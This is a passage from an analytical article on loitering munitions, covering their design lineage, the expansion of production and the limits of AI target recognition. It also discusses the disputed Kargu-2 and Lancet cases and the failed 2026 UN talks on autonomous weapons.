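| Kargu-2 | 2017 | 7 kg | 15 minutes | Infantry | People and light vehicles | Camera | Usually chooses target on video |

All four can wait before they strike, but for different reasons. Harpy waits for a radar to transmit. A soldier with a Switchblade usually has a fair idea of where the enemy is and uses the 15 minutes to find the target on video, check it and aim. Aviram notes that weapons with camera seekers need an operator until they lock on to the target. The makers of Lancet and Kargu-2, however, claim that their software can do some of the operator's work.

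No known sale, licence or engineer connects any of the three with Harpy. According to Drone Wars' summary of his 2023 survey, Gettinger sorts one-way attack drones into anti-radar, portable and Iranian types. He traces all of them to the period when armed forces moved from jet-powered target drones to remotely piloted aircraft. On this account, Harpy and Switchblade have a common ancestor, and neither descends from the other. He also finds that hobbyists' drones strongly influence new designs. These are a more likely model for a quadcopter like Kargu-2 than Harpy is.

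Lancet resembles another Israeli design, the Hero family from UVision, a company separate from IAI. It has cross-shaped wings, like six of the nine Hero models that Gettinger lists. *UAVs* (2026), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, reports that other countries' programmes have widely used the Hero series as a template. Aviram thinks Iran imitated it too, in a one-man weapon called Rezvan. IISS does not name Lancet as one of the copies, and resemblance is as weak an argument here as it was for the delta-winged drones. But if small loitering munitions do have an Israeli model, Hero is a better candidate than Harpy. IISS is also the source of the claim that Iran copied Harpy to make the first Shaheds, and it adds that the Shahed-136 was then widely copied itself. If IISS is right, Harpy has had more influence on drones that fly to fixed coordinates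 than on most of those that loiter.

### Cheap parts, infantry and government orders

Manufacturers in the 1980s could not buy small cameras, motors and batteries as cheaply as a hobbyist can now. IISS judges that Russia and Ukraine could probably not sustain their present output of drones without affordable off-the-shelf components. Only about a tenth of the Ukrainian companies now making drones were in the drone industry or a related one before 2022. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, reports that Ukraine went from seven companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 to more than 500 making 4.5 million in 2025. The 4.5 million are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles. Molloy says they act like miniature loitering munitions, though most surveys of loitering munitions would leave them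 out.

Larger drones have also become easier to make. CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal of the US Military Academy's counterterrorism centre, reports that small workshops assemble many long-range attack drones from commercial components, and that well-supported extremist groups could do the same. These builders do not need Harpy's design. Commercial parts also do not provide its anti-radiation seeker, which may be one reason cameras and satellite navigation have spread much further than such seekers.

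Infantry wanted a weapon that could hit targets out of sight without calling in artillery. Switchblade met this need for American special forces years before the war in Nagorno-Karabakh, and the US Marine Corps plans to begin giving portable loitering munitions to every infantry squad in 2027. The war in Ukraine increased the demand. IISS attributes the rapid adoption of small drones there partly to a static front, which led both armies to look for new tactical advantages. In all these cases, soldiers needed the weapons to fight other soldiers and vehicles, whereas Harpy's customers wanted to protect aircraft from radar-guided missiles.

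Government orders helped turn that demand into new models. Indian companies revealed at least 14 types within a few years, largely in response to requests from India's armed forces, according to Gettinger. Some governments ran competitions to create a domestic industry, which helps explain why the number of producing countries rose so fast. The Pentagon asked for about $622 million for one-way attack drones in its 2024 budget, 85 percent more than the year before. Forecast International's *The Evolving Landscape of Loitering Munitions* (2024) reports that Estonia agreed in May 2023 to pay IAI $110 million for long-range loitering munitions of an undisclosed model.

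Orders have since become much larger. Airforce Technology reports that the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program is to supply 300,000 one-way systems, and the US Army's secretary wants at least a million within two to three years, according to Quwa's *Every Drone-Producing Nation Needs China*. Shephard's *October drone digest* (2026) forecasts that annual world spending on loitering munitions will grow nearly fifty-fold between 2020 and 2029. The increase looks especially steep because 2020 came before most of the large orders.

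Dozens of countries now design loitering munitions, but recent export figures, unlike the counts of models, suggest that two suppliers account for most of the trade in drones. Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia*, reports data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in which the United States and Iran account for 86 percent of military drone exports. Israel, where Harpy, Harop and Hero all originated, is not one of the two main exporters. The figures include other kinds of drones, and the war in Ukraine dominates them.

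## Catalogues and combat reports on target recognition by AI

Most newer loitering munitions carry a camera, and an operator watching the video usually chooses the target. If software made that choice, these weapons would be autonomous in the same sense as Harpy, but recognizing targets would be much harder. Some manufacturers have advertised such software since at least 2018. It is harder to establish whether any army has let it choose targets in combat.

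### From a radar signal to an image

Automatic target recognition is software that classifies objects in sensor data as possible targets. Harpy matches radar frequencies, but this software usually has to work from camera images. Developers train it on large numbers of labelled pictures. It then searches each video frame for shapes like those it has learnt, such as a tank, and scores each candidate. Someone has to decide how high a score counts as a match. Lowering that threshold makes the weapon miss fewer real targets but attack more of the wrong objects.

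Target recognition by AI is attractive because the target need not transmit. A tank crew cannot hide by switching off, as a radar crew can, but it can disguise the tank with nets, branches or mud. The tank also looks different from above, from the side, in snow or after damage.

Even a correct classification may not show that an attack is lawful. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so identifying the model does not show which side it belongs to. A pick-up truck may be carrying ammunition or vegetables. Software may confuse a wounded soldier, whom the law protects, with one taking cover. Bode and Watts report that some legal experts see the difficulty of recognising soldiers who are out of the fight as a reason to ban all target profiles for people.

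Small error rates matter more in long searches. Suppose, for illustration, that software recognises 99 percent of tanks and mistakes 1 percent of other vehicles for tanks. A drone that flies over five tanks and 1,000 other vehicles will then mark about five tanks and ten other vehicles, so two-thirds of its matches will be wrong. The same problem affects any weapon that searches a large area for a few targets among many similar objects. Harpy's radar matching largely avoids it.

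Kelsey Atherton's 2021 commentary for Brookings lists other sources of error. Bad weather can obscure a camera's view, the software can label a tree as a person, and the program that steers the drone can miscalculate a distance. People can also deceive the software. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a little tape on a 35 mph road sign, and a Tesla driving itself sped up towards 85 mph. OpenAI showed that a recognition system identified a piece of fruit as an iPod when someone stuck a note reading "iPod" on it. Both demonstrations are more than five years old, and newer software may resist these particular tricks, but a wartime enemy has reason to look for others.

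### A catalogue of 24 weapons

Bode and Watts tried to find out how much of this technology manufacturers had already built into loitering munitions. Their 2023 catalogue covers 24 of them, from companies in ten states. They counted 14 with anti-personnel target profiles and 18 advertised for use in populated areas. At least eight appeared to have some kind of target or object recognition software, but Bode and Watts found AI mentioned for only two, Lancet-3 and Kargu-2. Lancet-3 is not among the eight, perhaps because manufacturers use these terms loosely.

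The figure of 14 is weaker evidence than it sounds that machines can recognise people. Elsewhere in their report, Bode and Watts describe 14 systems as able to carry a fragmentation warhead designed for use against people. Such a warhead makes a weapon suitable for attacking soldiers whether an operator or a program selects them, so it does not show that the weapon's software has a target profile for a human being. Similarly, the figure of 18 shows where manufacturers expect customers to fight, but does not measure how well any software works on a crowded street.

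The catalogue relies on open sources, such as brochures, ministry press releases, news reports and social media. Watts and Bode acknowledge that they have not used the weapons or seen them tested, and that they cannot tell whether armies use the autonomous features manufacturers list. Manufacturers also have reasons to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and to play it down when the United Nations takes an interest.

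Bode and Watts argue from this material that practice has lowered the accepted standard of human control. As armies gradually bought weapons with more automated targeting functions, whatever role remained for the operator came to count as sufficient, without open debate among states. A person still approves each strike in most of these weapons, but Bode and Watts write that such control may become "more nominal than meaningful". The operator may be a soldier close to the front, under fire, with only seconds to question what the software suggests. Bode and Watts cite the American Patriot air-defence batteries that hit friendly forces in Iraq in 2003 as evidence of what can go wrong under such pressure. An operator may also have to watch several drones. WB Group, which makes the Polish Warmate, claims that one person can control ten of them at once in a coordinated attack.

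Bode and Watts quote Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, who told Wired in March 2022 that the advertised autonomy often consists of "flight corrections and manoeuvring to hit a target identified by a human operator". Several entries in the catalogue fit this description. WB Group advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode" for Warmate, but only against targets that a person has selected. Elbit calls its SkyStriker fully autonomous and adds that it strikes "operator-designated targets". A Switchblade can follow a moving vehicle by itself once a soldier has marked it.

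Horowitz's point and the history of the weapons both weaken the claim that control has already declined. Harpy, one of the oldest systems in the catalogue, gives people less say over the specific target than its successor, Harop. An infantry soldier with a Switchblade may also see more of the target than a mortar crew would. Bode and Watts themselves conclude that human approval of specific targets is still a widely accepted principle.

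Their argument is more convincing about the kinds of targets and places involved. Harpy could strike only radars. Many newer weapons require a person to approve a strike, yet their makers sell them for attacks on people in towns, where a careless approval is much more likely to kill civilians. The standard of control may therefore have stayed the same or even risen while the task became harder. The requirement for approval may also be easy to remove. An official at AeroVironment, which makes Switchblade, told the Associated Press that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today".

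### Kargu-2 in Libya

Writers have described more than one attack as the first killing by a "killer robot". Armenia's defence ministry said an Azerbaijani Harop hit a bus in April 2016 and killed seven Armenian volunteers. Two years later Time magazine suggested they might have been the first people killed by such a machine, although Harop's operator normally picks the target on video. The better-known claim concerns Libya, where the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord was fighting forces loyal to the general Khalifa Haftar.

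The UN Panel of Experts on Libya described a March 2020 battle in a report dated 8 March 2021, in a passage that Bode and Watts reproduce. The Panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...", and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

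This is one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages, and its use of "or" means that ordinary armed drones may have done the hunting. The Panel mentions significant casualties in the battle but does not attribute any death to a Kargu-2 or say outright that the Kargu-2s were in an autonomous mode during an attack.

A weapon that works without a data link need not choose its own target. In a 2018 promotional video, Kargu-2's manufacturer, STM, advertised the "ability to autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". A drone sent to coordinates can work without a link, but a person has chosen where it will strike. The Panel's word "find" suggests that Kargu-2 can also locate targets itself, as does another part of the video, in which it appears to identify a parked pick-up truck before hitting it. Software cannot determine from a pick-up truck's shape whether it is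 military or civilian.

Zachary Kallenborn, an American security analyst, discussed the case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists under the headline "Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly". A second article two weeks later was headlined "If a Killer Robot Were Used, Would We Know?" According to Bode and Watts, Kallenborn considers it extremely difficult to verify whether a weapon selected its target autonomously. The wreck of a drone would probably look the same whether a soldier or a program had ordered the dive. Flight logs or an operator's testimony would be much better evidence, but Bode and Watts cite neither.

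STM denied the claim. Its chief executive at the time, Hakan Güleryüz, said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. A spokesperson dismissed the information in the UN report as "speculative, unverified". But Güleryüz also said that STM's AI was used for "designating and differentiating humans, animals, vehicles, etc." as well as for navigation. By STM's own account, the software can classify people, and the dispute is over whether a classification can set off an attack without an operator.

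Before the report attracted attention, STM advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep learning algorithms. Afterwards it said that the operator carried out strikes and that autonomy was limited to navigation, though it still listed an automatic target recognition system. Bode and Watts think that STM probably changed its language rather than the drone. This is plausible and makes the denial less persuasive, but the old advertisements don't prove what happened in Libya. Kargu-2 may well have been able to attack by itself in March 2020, but it remains unproven that it did so or that it killed anyone.

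### Lancet and other drones in Ukraine

People who took apart a captured Lancet in Ukraine found a Jetson TX2, a compact computer made by the American company Nvidia and suited to image recognition. In *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, a study for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, Faragasso concludes that the module lets the drone "autonomously seek and track specific objects alone or in groups". Faragasso later describes a more modest use, in which the module helps identify possible targets and passes the information to an operator on the ground.

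Lancet's processor is powerful enough to analyse the munition's own video, but it could support either arrangement. Only examining the software would reveal what happens after Lancet recognises a vehicle. Faragasso relies on an article in Forbes for the claim that Lancets can attack autonomously in groups. Russia has claimed to have used a newer, tube-launched version, Izdeliye-53, in combat, but Faragasso reports that no evidence of its use has emerged.

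What is known about the Lancet's ordinary use suggests that people select its targets. A crew of two launches it, and an operator controls it from the ground. Ukrainian officials noticed that Lancets tend to strike while Russian reconnaissance drones are in the area, which suggests that someone has often found the target before the Lancet arrives. Its manufacturer, ZALA Aero, calls it "capable of autonomously locating and striking a given target", in the version quoted by Bode and Watts, but "given" may mean that a person has already picked the target.

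Claims about AI can also spread from one weapon to another. Many English-language reports stated that the KUB-BLA, another ZALA loitering munition, recognises and classifies targets with AI. Bode and Watts traced this claim to a fact sheet from ZALA's parent group, which describes a recognition technology under development but does not mention the KUB-BLA.

Ukrainian statements are also hard to reconcile. In October 2022 Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar said that Ukraine "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". But in January 2023 the Associated Press quoted him as saying of attacks without human approval, "We have not crossed this line yet". In the first statement he may have meant only that drones flew their missions automatically, not that they chose what to attack. In the same article Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, called loitering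 munitions without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step".

Jamming is a strong reason to take that step. According to a RUSI study cited by Aviram, Russian electronic warfare units brought down about 90 percent of Ukrainian drones in March and April 2022. A drone that can hold on to a target by itself may still hit it after losing its link. The operator can choose the target and lock on before the jamming takes effect, then leave the last part of the flight to the software. But a drone that must find its target after losing the link needs full recognition.

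In June 2025 Aviram still considered that second kind of camera-guided weapon a future development. Aviram expected affordable and reliable recognition software to remove the need for an operator before lock-on and to make the data link optional. Manufacturers are working in that direction. In September 2026 Israel National News reported that UVision, the Israeli company behind the Hero family, was working with the Estonian company LendurAI to put "advanced AI and autonomous capabilities" into its loitering munitions for an undisclosed NATO member (*Israel's loitering munition waits to strike, now with a NATO connection*, 2026). Horowitz's caution also applies here, because the phrase could cover navigation without satellites, tracking after lock-on or independent target selection.

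By November 2026 many governments treated military AI as a present problem. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, reports that supporters of a treaty pointed to AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. "AI-powered" is a broad description. For example, the M5 reconnaissance drone, made by the Russian company Albatross, uses an Nvidia module and can help soldiers find targets, but does not attack them.

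### Rules for targets, places and durations

While Harpy was the standard example, the debate mostly concerned whether a machine should choose its own target. Once weapons could attack vehicles and people, proposals for regulation became more specific. In 2021 the ICRC asked states to rule out autonomous weapons that "target human beings", and to limit others to "objects that are military objectives by nature". It also wanted limits on how long such weapons could operate, the area they could cover, and their use where civilians are present.

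Under these rules, Harpy's targets would be allowed, but a nine-hour search over a wide area might exceed the limits on time and place. A Kargu-2 that hunted retreating fighters by itself would be illegal anywhere. A Lancet that picked out a howitzer by itself might be acceptable for a few minutes over an empty field but not over a town. If an operator approved each strike, none of the three would count as an autonomous weapon system, and these limits would not apply. The disputed facts about Libya and Lancet therefore affect whether the limits would cover those cases.

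Bode and Watts want states to preserve direct human assessment of each target and to prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions. Read literally, this prohibition would cover most modern image recognition, including software that only suggests targets to an operator. Compliance would be hard to verify because an inspector would have to examine the software.

Opponents of new treaty rules, notably Russia and the United States, have argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Others defend loitering munitions as precise. An American special forces soldier quoted by Bode and Watts called them "a good option for urban warfare because they can be very precise". In a 2017 study, the Center for the Study of the Drone suggested that loitering might "enable increased capacity to discriminate between combatants and non-combatants" compared with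 mortars and rockets. Neither was arguing against a treaty, but precision is relevant to that debate because soldiers who lose a precise weapon may use a less precise one.

That argument works best for a weapon with a camera and an attentive operator, which most of the proposed rules would allow. It does not show that software would choose targets as well as the operator does. A stronger objection is that requiring human approval can make these weapons less useful in combat. Atherton, who takes the risks of autonomy seriously, concedes in the Brookings commentary that direct human control "undermines the military utility of these weapons" where an enemy jams communications, which is where armies most want weapons that can recognize targets themselves.

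The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts made little progress in 2021 and 2022. In February 2023, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, and 57 states endorsed a non-binding call for responsible military AI at a separate summit.

The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was meant to decide whether treaty negotiations would begin. At its mid-point, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate one within a year. An all-night session ended just before five in the morning on 21 November without agreement on a mandate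 to negotiate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian.

The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reports that the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a specific mandate for binding rules. Mills dates the new work to 2028 and names Israel, the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding treaty, whereas Bot Mutiny attributes the collapse to Russian objections. Because the new mandate also requires consensus, any one of these states could block the resulting text.
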